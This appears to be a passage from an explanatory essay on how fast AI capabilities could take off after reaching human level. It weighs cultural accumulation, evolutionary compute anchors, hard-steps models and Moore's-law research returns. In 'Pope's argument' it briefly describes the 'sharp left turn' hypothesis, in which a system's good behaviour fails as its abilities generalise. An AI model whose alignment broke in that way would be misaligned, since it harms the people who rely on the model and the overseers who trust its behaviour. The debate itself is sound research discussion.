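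Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge, but he doubts they are all the way across. People still have to teach each other through speech and writing, whereas AI systems might transfer complete skills or make thousands of copies of an Einstein that could read one another's thoughts. He suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way across, but he acknowledges that going from no accumulation to 1% might bring a larger gain than going from 1% to 99%.

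In a simple model, each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge settles at 1/(1 − f) units. Raising f from zero to 1% increases the stock from 1 to about 1.01, while raising it from 50% to 99% increases it from 2 to 100. If f reaches 1, the stock grows forever. Later improvements matter most in this model because old knowledge stays useful and every loss compounds. If a few basic ideas gave most of the benefit, the first improvement would matter most. Yudkowsky mentions the printing press as evidence against that possibility, since the industrial growth that followed it seems to have exceeded anything that came from speech or writing.

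The same dispute arises over general intelligence. Humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees apparently cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven. Perhaps a mind that reaches this level can think about anything thinkable. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a theorem to that effect. Yudkowsky finds this argument less convincing than the one from communication, because many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. Such a person, given endless time and paper, could simulate John von Neumann by hand and still not understand the algebra.

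Yudkowsky adds that every invention is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet people keep inventing things. He expects more thresholds ahead, partly because an AI system could rework itself in ways people cannot. This is a good reason not to assume the large gains are over, but the argument includes no estimate of how large the next one is. He also concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

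### Pope's argument

Some people who expect an abrupt takeoff think AI training will repeat a pattern from human history. Natural selection shaped the brain slowly, but the brain's own learning then increased human abilities far faster than selection could. Training might similarly produce an AI system whose own learning improves its abilities faster than training does. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares called this a "sharp left turn", and he expects the system's good behaviour to fail as its abilities extend to new fields.

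Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. In most species, each generation learns a great deal that is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, after natural selection has slightly changed how common they are. Human culture also passes on part of what each generation learned, so the next one can start from there.

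Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. He calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the lasting culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Brains had been improving smoothly, but most of what they learned was lost. Human abilities rose sharply once culture began to preserve more of what people learned.

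The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative. It depends on the assumption that one update to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which nobody has measured, and on a guess about the fraction that survives. But the argument would still hold if the true ratio were a thousand times smaller.

Pope argues that AI developers do not waste learning in this way. They try out settings on small models and spend most of their computing power on a single large run, rather than training billions of small models, deleting them and then slightly adjusting the design. New models usually start from scratch, but each leading model also uses several times as much computation as the last. If every run uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together total about 11% of the newest. Recovering everything learned in them would therefore bring a much smaller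 gain than culture did.

Pope concludes that forecasters should stop using human evolution as evidence about AI takeoff. In his analogy, car makers would learn almost nothing about their own fire risks from a company whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new training data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to study in advance.

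### Replies to Pope

Critics first object that other animals also pass on what they learn, through teaching and imitation, and that monkeys devote many neurons to matching the actions they see. If better transmission offered such a large advantage, it is odd that evolution made so little use of it. Alternatively, culture may have been a new search process, in which ideas spread between brains and competed, and people evolved to absorb more once there was more worth absorbing. If so, the start may have depended on finding some particular idea or practice, and AI systems might find something equally productive. Pope's defenders answer that imitation conveys far less than speech, and that other animals rarely improve on what they copy.

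Another objection is that the sudden rise in human abilities must count at least slightly in favour of an abrupt AI takeoff, since most people would count a steady rise over millions of years against one. Pope's explanation could make this evidence very weak, but only to the extent that the explanation is certain, and the dispute over Tasmania shows that much about cultural accumulation remains unsettled.

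The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts much of Pope's account of transmission but considers it incomplete. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) argues that progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models can already share ideas very efficiently. Byrnes illustrates the other two steps with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data.

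Chess programs can improve like this because the rules determine who won, and AI systems for mathematics can use software that checks proofs. No such checker exists for law, economics or military strategy. People make progress in these fields partly by judging whether an idea makes sense, and their judgement improves with practice. An AI system that could do the same, and keep the results, might go far beyond the human knowledge it began with.

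Byrnes therefore rejects Pope's suggestion that the need to collect new data would limit such a system. Some scientists learn much more than others from the same number of experiments, and published papers contain a lot of data that nobody has analysed well. One of the main remaining disagreements between Byrnes and Pope is how much an AI system could gain from better judgement alone. Byrnes's examples show that there is some gain, but most sciences eventually require new experiments.

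### Engineers in evolution's place

Both sides so far have compared evolution with AI training, if only to reject the comparison. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposes a different match, in which engineers take the place of natural selection. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities like a person's.)

| Human history | Evolution compared with training | Evolution compared with engineering |
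|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training process | Engineers who design the software |
| Genome | The trained model's weights | The code for training and running the system |
| Learning during a lifetime | Learning the trained model does on its own | The training process |
| An adult's thinking | What the model later becomes able to do | The trained model |

His reason is that automated search works best for programs that take little computing power to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as an image classifier. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on powerful computers but rest on fairly simple principles, and people have designed almost all the successful ones. Engineers likewise built flying machines by studying wings and air, not by breeding generations of machines and keeping those that flew best.

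If Byrnes is right, the time evolution took to turn an ape into a human corresponds to the time engineers need to find a better learning algorithm. Forecasters can infer almost nothing about how long engineers will need from how long evolution took, because engineers can plan ahead and borrow from each other. Early humans also had little reason to share ideas before others listened, or to listen before others shared. AI developers can avoid that problem by training their systems on books people have already written.

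This does not rule out an abrupt takeoff. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a commentary, describes Byrnes's later version of the comparison, in which a designer called Ev sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. She would return to find cities and video games, which her design made possible but which she never planned. An AI system that learned for a long time with little supervision could surprise its designers in the same way. Byrnes's comparison does not rely on the evolutionary timetable, but it still allows for a learning system to change greatly once it starts to build on its own discoveries.

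### The Flynn effect

Scores on intelligence tests rose throughout the twentieth century. This trend, called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, is a second test of what culture can do without a new kind of brain. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of about 2.8 points per decade, or about 28 points over a century, which is almost two standard deviations. Scores rose about 4.1 points per decade on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems, but only 2.1 on tests of acquired knowledge.

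Genes could not have changed enough in three or four generations to explain this. Better nutrition and less childhood disease may have helped brains develop, so the brains themselves may have changed somewhat. Longer schooling and smaller families are other likely causes. Flynn emphasised a change in habits of thought. Modern life trains people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, while their great-grandparents thought more often about concrete objects and their uses.

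The trend has reversed in some countries. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused*, studied Norwegian men who took military entrance tests. Scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so changes in which families had children cannot explain it.

The rise in scores probably also overstates the rise in intelligence. By modern standards, the average person in 1900 would have scored around 70, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability, yet people then ran railways and universities. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?*, compared five sets of scores from different generations. The gains did not follow the pattern expected if only the underlying abilities had risen, so part of the increase probably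 reflects familiarity with the kinds of question on the tests.

Even with that discount, the Flynn effect is evidence that culture kept improving human thinking after people could talk, though it gives little support to an intelligence explosion. Its steady pace is only weak evidence that intelligence grows through many small improvements, as some forecasters infer, because an average over millions of people would look smooth even if the cause were one powerful idea spreading slowly through schools. The reversal is more informative because it shows that better test performance did not keep producing further gains, even though each generation taught the next. Universal schooling may itself be a one-time gain. However, hardly anyone was using the extra ability to work out how to raise test scores, whereas AI developers would use better AI to improve AI.

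### Observations that could settle the dispute

Researchers could run an experiment based on Byrnes's locked building. They would give a group of AI systems a fixed body of knowledge, with no new data and no automatic checker, let them work for months, and save their conclusions. If the systems' understanding of a subject such as economics kept improving without levelling off, that would show that Byrnes's missing ingredient exists and has a large effect. If saving their conclusions helped only a little, that would support Pope's claim that AI development has no large store of wasted learning.

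Yudkowsky's position could be tested by comparing AI designs that use the same training text and computing power. If a small change in design produced a large jump across many fields, AI would have repeated something like the step from ape to human. Vinding's account predicts that a system cut off from the wider economy would fall well behind systems that could trade and collaborate with it.

In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not yet select ideas and build on them to any significant degree. A model might identify a mistake during a conversation, but its weights stayed the same, so it didn't permanently learn from the correction. He said this could change within a year. He thought OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, had probably learned to do so on problems with known answers, and it had also improved on new problems in science and mathematics.

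Such models have reopened debate over Pope's argument that no sensible developer would give an inner learning process vastly more effort than the process that shapes it. Some readers see very long chains of reasoning as a step in that direction. Others answer that developers can train directly on the contents of the reasoning, while evolution could never write an animal's experiences into its genes. Pope considered another route more plausible, in which AI systems contribute to AI research. This is Good's loop, which Cunningham and colleagues judged still too weak in 2026.

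## Evolution as a search process

Byrnes likened engineers to natural selection and concluded that we can infer almost nothing from evolution's timetable about how long engineers will take. Other forecasters think evolution at least sets an upper limit on how much searching engineers will need. They treat natural selection as a search that tries out animals, keeps the designs that reproduce, and eventually found one that can do physics. Since that search had no foresight, they argue, people who can plan ahead should need no more searching than it did. The argument requires an estimate of how much searching evolution did, and some reason to believe that it didn't succeed on Earth just by luck.

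### Counting every brain

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra added up the computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans, measured in floating-point operations (each a single addition or multiplication by a computer).

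Nearly all animals have neurons, so nervous systems are probably about as old as the animal kingdom, which began some 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, and Cotra rounds it to 10^16. She assumes that the typical animal over this period was tiny. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of small worms, are alive today, and she takes 10^21 as the average number of animals at any moment. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she allows each animal 10^4 operations per second. Multiplying the three gives

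10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

Large brains hardly change the total. Seven billion people at 10^15 operations per second each add 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the 10^25 from the worms, and the human population reached the billions only very recently. If a worm lives for about a week, the total corresponds to roughly 2 × 10^31 animals, each performing about six billion operations in its life. Very little of this computation improved the next design because, as Pope pointed out, most of what animals learn is lost when they die.

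Cotra herself doubted that 10^41 was the best guide, and she gave it only a 10% weight in her forecast. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations to train. On her estimate, all the animals alive at one time performed that many in less than a second. By that measure, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like creatures. She also saw obvious ways to save computation. The food supply determined how many worms there were, regardless of how many a search for intelligence needed, and luck often decided which animals survived, whereas engineers could design tests that depended less on luck. She thought there was about a 90% chance that 10^41 operations or fewer would be enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.

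Even so, 10^41 is 10^18 times the computation used to train AlphaStar, or about 60 doublings. If computers doubled in power every two years and nothing else changed, 60 doublings would take 120 years. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had made a similar estimate, that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's law. Cotra expected better algorithms to lower the requirement to about 10^36 by 2100.

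In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the criticisms that followed and tried to work out how much each would change the number.

| Method or correction | Operations |
|---|---|
| Cotra's count of brain activity | 10^41 |
| Solar energy, converted at the efficiency of the human body | at most 2 × 10^40 |
| Solar energy, converted at the efficiency of the human brain | at most 6 × 10^40 |
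| Solar energy, converted at the theoretical limit of efficiency | at most 10^45 |
| Cotra's count, corrected for Earth's possible luck | 10^41 to 10^47 |
| Simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules | 10^60 |

The forecaster Ege Erdil supplied the figure of 10^45 and the correction for luck. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced his theoretical limit with the efficiency of bodies and brains, and prefer 2 × 10^40 as an upper bound. This bound is close to Cotra's number, but that is only mildly reassuring because both calculations rely on a guess about how many operations a piece of nervous tissue performs.

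The range is so wide partly because the critics are estimating different things. Cotra counted the computation done by brains. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics, pointed out that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require a world for the animals to live in, bodies to connect them to it, and a range of possible brain designs to search through. Nuño Sempere also emphasized the need for a simulated world. In the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a commenter suggests using one graphics card for each human-sized creature. Ten billion cards at 5 × 10^14 operations per second come to 5 × 10^24, half of Cotra's figure for brains. But this leaves out the worms, and if each of them also needed a card, simulating the environment would take fifty billion times as much computation as the brains.

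Marius Hobbhahn objected in the other direction, arguing that evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the estimate deserves a weight of 3%. Yudkowsky would discard the whole method because he expects new ideas in AI to make such comparisons irrelevant. Ahuja and Schmidt think the method matters less now that forecasters can extrapolate from AI systems themselves.

### Evolution against an engineer

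Natural selection is slow partly because a useful mutation can spread only by inheritance. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky considers a mutation whose bearers have 3% more children than everyone else, in a population of 100,000. With the formula from population genetics given earlier, 2 ln(N)/s, the time it needs to reach the whole population is

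2 × ln(100,000) / 0.03 = 2 × 11.51 / 0.03 ≈ 768 generations

For humans this is about 19,000 years. The time the mutation needs grows with the logarithm of population size, so a population five times as large raises it only to 875 generations.

Such a mutation has only a 6% chance of spreading, and if it dies out, the same copying error has to happen again before it gets another chance. In a population of a million, with one error per hundred million letters of DNA, a particular error occurs about once in a hundred generations, so on average about 1,700 generations pass before one occurs that will spread. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a car industry in which every 2% improvement to the engine took a thousand generations to adopt and had only a 4% chance of being adopted.

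Mutations that have to spread in sequence are slower still. If mutation B gives a 5% advantage only alongside mutation A, and 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. A programmer can write a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and post it online for others to use, whereas an improvement in snake venom doesn't spread to foxes. Engineers can also reach designs that have no useful intermediate stages. Yudkowsky counts only three times that a freely rotating wheel evolved, always at a microscopic scale.

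These comparisons favour the engineer so heavily that Yudkowsky expects every stage of building intelligence to be easier for people than for natural selection. But the 768 generations measure how long one mutation takes to spread. To estimate how hard intelligence is to produce, we would also need to know how many mutations it took and how many had to come one after another. The few hundred thousand generations since the split from chimpanzees allow time for perhaps 400 such mutations in strict sequence, and thousands more could have been spreading at the same time.

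The bound also suggests only a maximum difficulty for the problem. The right algorithm might be a page long, or it might take nearly as much computation to find as evolution used. Slow trial and error can still be worthwhile if each trial takes little computation. On a fast computer, 768 rounds of testing can be worth running for a 3% gain when nobody understands the system well enough to plan improvements.

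Yudkowsky also considers how long evolution took at different stages. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI system as able as *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years over the earlier stretch and less than two million over the later one. He describes human intelligence as the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. He admits that engineers could reach every level faster than evolution did and still divide their time differently between the stages, but he sees no reason to expect the last stretch to be disproportionately slow for them.

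In a footnote he allows one exception, which is that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like *Homo erectus*, much as chess programs beat people at chess without thinking as people do. Something like that has happened. Language came very late in evolution but early in AI, so AI developers are not producing abilities in the order evolution did, and the timing of evolution's last few steps is a weak guide to the timing of advances in AI.

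### Only the winners can look back

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the usual argument from evolution ignores a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only certain outcomes could have been observed. Anyone who asks how hard intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. They would find that evolution had produced them whether intelligence arose on every suitable planet or on only one in a billion.

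It matters for Cotra's estimate because 10^41 is the number of operations a successful search used. If evolution gets as far as humans on only one in a million Earth-like planets, rerunning it until it succeeds would take about a million attempts on average, or 10^47 operations, which is also the top of the range in the table.

How much the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose a universe has a trillion suitable planets, and two theories seem equally likely beforehand. Intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand under the "easy" theory, which gives a billion civilisations, and on one in a billion under the "hard" theory, which gives a thousand.

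Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. Every observer in either universe sees a planet where intelligence evolved, so the observation leaves the odds even. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn from all the observers who might have existed. The easy universe has a million times as many observers, so it becomes a million times as likely as the other, and the argument from evolution still holds. But anyone who accepts this assumption should be almost sure that the universe is crowded before seeing any astronomical evidence.

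Shulman and Bostrom also found some evidence that would count under either assumption, both in the timing of evolution and in animals outside the human lineage.

### Crows and octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was something like a flatworm. Since then, octopuses have become good at solving puzzles and crows at making tools. Suppose the chance that a line of descent from that worm would lead to an animal this clever were one in a million. The selection effect could explain why it happened in the human line, since otherwise nobody would exist to ask the question. It could not explain why it also happened in the lines leading to crows and octopuses, because humans could ask the question without them. Repeated success therefore suggests that this level of intelligence is fairly easy to reach from a simple nervous system.

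All these animals inherited their neurons from the same ancient ancestor, so they cannot show how hard it was to evolve a nervous system. They also fall short of human intelligence. Shulman's slides on the subject list three possible readings. First, human-level intelligence may evolve easily once animals have nervous systems. Second, the step from a crow, an octopus or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one. Third, the common ancestor may have had a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend, and no intelligent observers evolved on planets where worms had a worse one.

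### Locks and lockpickers

The timing of evolution bears on which reading is right. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken roughly as long to evolve as stars like the Sun last, which would be a strange coincidence if the two processes are unrelated. Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets* explains his suggestion that intelligence ordinarily takes far longer than a star's lifetime to evolve, so on the few planets where it does evolve, it tends to appear late. In later versions of the idea, intelligence requires a handful of "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the time available.

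Yudkowsky illustrates the mathematics with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so nearly everyone fails. Surprisingly, the few who succeed do not spend most of their time on the hardest locks.

Take just two locks, and suppose that the time to open lock A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 hours, and for lock B anything from 0 to 20. The chance of opening A in 1.5 to 1.6 hours and B in 0.4 to 0.5 hours is

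(0.1 / 200) × (0.1 / 20) = 0.0000025

Swapping the two times doesn't change the product. People who opened both locks within two hours are therefore no more likely to have spent a long time on A than on B, even though A is ten times as hard. People who open five locks within five hours spend an average of 50 minutes on each lock and have an average of 50 minutes left over.

Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through the time when a planet can support life. Cowing (2025), summarizing a recent paper on the model, reports that Earth became habitable between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago and that all life will die out in about a billion years, give or take half a billion. That makes a window of about 5.2 billion years. With five hard steps, the average gap would be about 870 million years, and the last step would come about that long before the end of the window, which is close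 to when humans appeared.

In this model, the rise from ape to human looks far too quick to have been a hard step. The chance that a given gap lasts no more than g years is 1 − (1 − g/5.2 billion)^5. That is about 0.7% for the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, and about 5% for the fifty million years that Yudkowsky allows between mouse-like ancestors and humans. Yudkowsky concludes that a hard step more likely came earlier, perhaps between spiders and lizards, or at the origin of life or of multicellular organisms. If the model is right, the timing counts against Shulman's reading that the step to humans was the hard one.

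In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that human evolution involved no "hard steps", meaning highly improbable ones. The early Earth may have been unfit for complex cells, animals and people, and each may have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it. On this account, environmental changes determined when each appeared, and humans evolved "on time", neither early nor late. Steps that seem to have happened only once need not have been improbable either, because the first group to succeed may have prevented others from following, or other successful lines may have died out and left no trace.

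This is an alternative explanation of the same dates and does not refute Carter's. Astronomers might eventually help decide between the two by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars, as Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration, suggests. If there are no hard steps, those atmospheres should show the full range of types that Earth has passed through since its early history.

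If Mills and colleagues are right, Cotra's number needs little correction for luck. Their account also makes the time evolution took weaker evidence of how difficult it was, since much of that time was a delay until the planet changed. But most of this delay came before the first neurons, so it isn't included in Cotra's count.

### Reaching human level and going beyond it

A step that was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers. Complex cells and multicellular bodies each took around a billion years to evolve, but people have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts. Yudkowsky argues that even a step so unlikely that mice evolved on only one planet in 10^50 might give a human designer little difficulty. He draws one tentative prediction about takeoff from the hard-step model. If many different self-improving AI systems all got stuck at the same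 point below the level of a mouse, that point might be an evolutionary hard step, and further progress could be easy for the first system to get past it.

Otherwise, the amount of search needed to reach human intelligence is little evidence about how fast ability would rise beyond it. Suppose developers spend a year and 10^30 operations training the first human-level AI. If the next equally large gain takes 10^29 operations, the same computers could finish in about five weeks. If it takes 10^33, they would need a thousand years. Both cases are consistent with the same history up to human level, and both would still be if the first human-level AI had taken 10^41 operations.

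Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* recounts how Cotra made several guesses at the computation required and estimated when effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would reach that level. A higher requirement makes that date later, but it doesn't imply that the takeoff afterwards will be gradual.

It could even do the reverse. Completing a training run of 10^41 operations in a year would take computers capable of about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. If the finished system ran on 10^15 operations per second, Cotra's central figure for a human brain, those computers could run three billion billion copies of it. If training took only 10^27 operations, the same calculation gives about 30,000 copies. The harder problem would therefore leave its solvers with a far larger workforce on the first day. Whether that workforce's progress then sped up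 or slowed as problems got harder would depend on r, the returns to research effort. Estimating r requires records of research and its results, which the fossil record does not contain.

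## Moore's law and the researchers behind it

The semiconductor industry has records that fossils cannot provide, since chip companies report their research spending and anyone can count the transistors on the chips they sell. Economists have used these figures to estimate that the returns to research effort, r, are about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1. Chips also matter more to takeoff than most technologies because AI systems run on them. If AI systems took over chip design, they could use each better chip to run more AI researchers or faster ones.

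### Density, speed and cost

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in 1965 and revised it after seeing more data. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) treats it as an observation that became a goal for the industry, and objects to calling it a law. The early pace depended on a compromise, because making components smaller let engineers fit more of them on a chip but also produced more faulty chips.

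Intel's first microprocessor went on sale in 1971 with about 2,300 transistors. In 2013, Yudkowsky noted that Intel's largest Core i7 chip had more than two billion. That is nearly twenty doublings in 42 years, or one every 2.1 years.

People also use the name "Moore's law" for other trends. One is growth in serial speed, which is how fast a processor carries out steps that must follow one another. That trend broke down in 2004, although transistor density kept rising, and chip designers have since used the extra transistors mainly to do more calculations at the same time. Another is the falling cost of computing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in the graphics chips that run AI grows about 1.35-fold a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips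 has grown faster, by about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, largely because companies also bought many more of them.

Speed and density would help AI researchers in different ways. A chip that is twice as fast lets one researcher finish in half the time, while a chip with twice as many transistors at the same price lets two researchers work side by side. Yudkowsky expects speed to be worth more. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the reverse is not always possible because some steps have to wait for others. Since 2004, Moore's law has mostly increased density rather than speed.

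### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep transistor density rising. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. The total includes spending on laboratory equipment as well as salaries. Less able researchers usually earn less, so hiring many of them raises the measure by less than it raises the headcount.

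Research effort in this sense grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. The economists assumed that density doubled every two years throughout, equivalent to continuous growth of 35% a year. The growth rate per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, and the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep density growing at that rate.

The factor of 18 depends on whose spending counts. Companies such as Intel also do research unrelated to packing transistors onto processors. In the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, which for Intel fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. This lowered the increase to 8-fold. A broader count raised it to 26-fold, and counting only Intel and its rival AMD gave 352-fold. That last figure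 mostly reflects Intel's own growth, because in 1971 the company was new and did only 0.4% of the industry's research.

These growth rates are enough to estimate r. In the research equation, when density and research effort both grow steadily, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of density. The economists set λ to 1, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and r = λ/β is about 5. Using the narrowest count of research would raise r to about 7, and counting only Intel and AMD would lower it to about 2.6.

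Setting λ to 1 assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.75, the same data would imply a β of about 0.15, and r would still be about 5, because data from a period of steady growth determine only the ratio of λ to β. But λ does affect how fast an AI feedback loop would run. Bloom and his colleagues defend setting it to 1 partly by noting that research effort grew slowly. They accept that doubling that effort within a year could cause much more duplication, which is relevant to an AI workforce that might double within months.

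Some of the ideas that improved chips came from other fields, such as materials science, whose spending is not in the total. This outside help would make chip researchers look more productive, so it doesn't undermine the economists' finding that research productivity declined. The omission matters more for forecasting takeoff. If uncounted research produced part of the progress, the estimate of r is too high, and an AI workforce that only designed chips would not get more of that outside help as it grew.

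### Why both sides cite the same data

Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. Yet β, which is meant to measure how quickly improvements become harder to find, is much lower for chips. This is because β compares the fall in research productivity with how far the technology advanced over the same period, and chips advanced much further.

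| Field | Fall in research productivity per year | β | r, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Companies on US stock markets, by sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.1–0.2 |

From 1971 to 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times, while transistor density doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Measuring productivity by percentage growth hides this, because 1% is far more transistors on a modern chip than on an early one. Adding 1% to a chip with two billion transistors adds 20 million, nearly 9,000 times as many as the first microprocessor had.

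Economists who worry about growth focus on the 18-fold increase in the workforce. Better chips do not create more human engineers, so companies have to keep hiring, and eventually they will run out of people to hire. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion focus on how much faster chip density grew than the workforce. If the two had grown in step, the workforce would have grown three million-fold. Yudkowsky passes on a remark by Carl Shulman that Intel does not employ 343 million people. The industry achieved exponential growth even though its workforce grew far more slowly than its chips improved, a handicap that AI researchers running on those chips would not have.

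Both conclusions are correct, but the second needs qualifying. Chips are close to the most favourable case in the table, so Moore's law is an optimistic precedent for AI. The economists found a better case only in one of their two measures of cotton yields, where research productivity rose slightly.

The estimate also depends on the unit. Suppose what people can do with a chip doubles only when its density rises 32-fold, which is five doublings. Measured by usefulness, r would then be 1 instead of 5. Density is a reasonable unit for estimating how many copies of an AI researcher a chip can run, since twice the transistors can run roughly twice the copies, but a poor one for predicting how much smarter a researcher becomes with twice the transistors.

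### Returns across the whole economy

MacAskill and Moorhouse needed an estimate for technology in general, so they used the economy-wide figures. They followed Bloom and colleagues in setting λ to 0.75, which gives a β of 2.4 and an r of about 0.3. In this model, increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year raises productivity by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% / 2.4).

If the number of AI researchers rose only in proportion to the economy's productivity, this loop would fade quickly, with each doubling taking about three times as long as the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to bring about a century of technological progress within a decade. Their forecast does not require r to exceed 1 for the economy as a whole, because they expect better AI software and the purchase of more chips to also increase the AI workforce.

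By their calculation, making progress ten times as fast straight away would take 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as many researchers, because some would duplicate each other's work. Faster progress would also exhaust the easier ideas ten times as fast, so research effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, a 29-fold increase over the decade. Multiplied together, these increases come to about 620 times the original effort. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in total, which they calculate would produce more than 300 years of progress.

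The large margin depends on thinking being able to replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a less favourable model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which researchers take on the most easily divided work first, so each additional researcher adds less. The growth rate then rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress about thirteenfold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that in this model a century of progress might not fit into a decade.

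An r of 0.3 for the economy is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff if r is above 1 for the technologies that AI runs on. The two main candidates are chips and AI software. The high figure for chips comes from a period when every researcher was human.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky imagines what would happen if the researchers were software. He starts from a popular version of Moore's law in which computing speed doubles every 18 months, and he assumes that human researchers working at a constant speed achieve this. Then researchers who run on computers replace them. Their first doubling takes 18 months. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months' worth of work in nine months, and the one after that in 4.5. The total is

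18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 / (1 − 1/2) = 36 months

The twentieth doubling would take about 90 seconds, and computing speed would become infinite after three years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described the same series in 1985, starting with a doubling that takes two years and ending after four years. Yudkowsky thinks the series contains an important hint that research ought to go substantially faster if researchers can use their results to speed up their own thinking. He does not offer the series as a forecast.

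The series leaves out the growing difficulty of improving chips, which the 18-fold rise in research effort makes it possible to include. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, each doubling of speed doubles the amount of research done per month but makes the next doubling about 15% harder. The pace rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, so each doubling takes 0.574 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 18, 10.3, 5.9 and 3.4 months, and the total is

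18 / (1 − 0.574) ≈ 42 months

A decline in research productivity that looks severe in the economists' data would therefore delay the hypothetical explosion by only six months. Duplicated work would delay it more. If better chips provided more researchers instead of faster ones, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.15, the total would be about 53 months.

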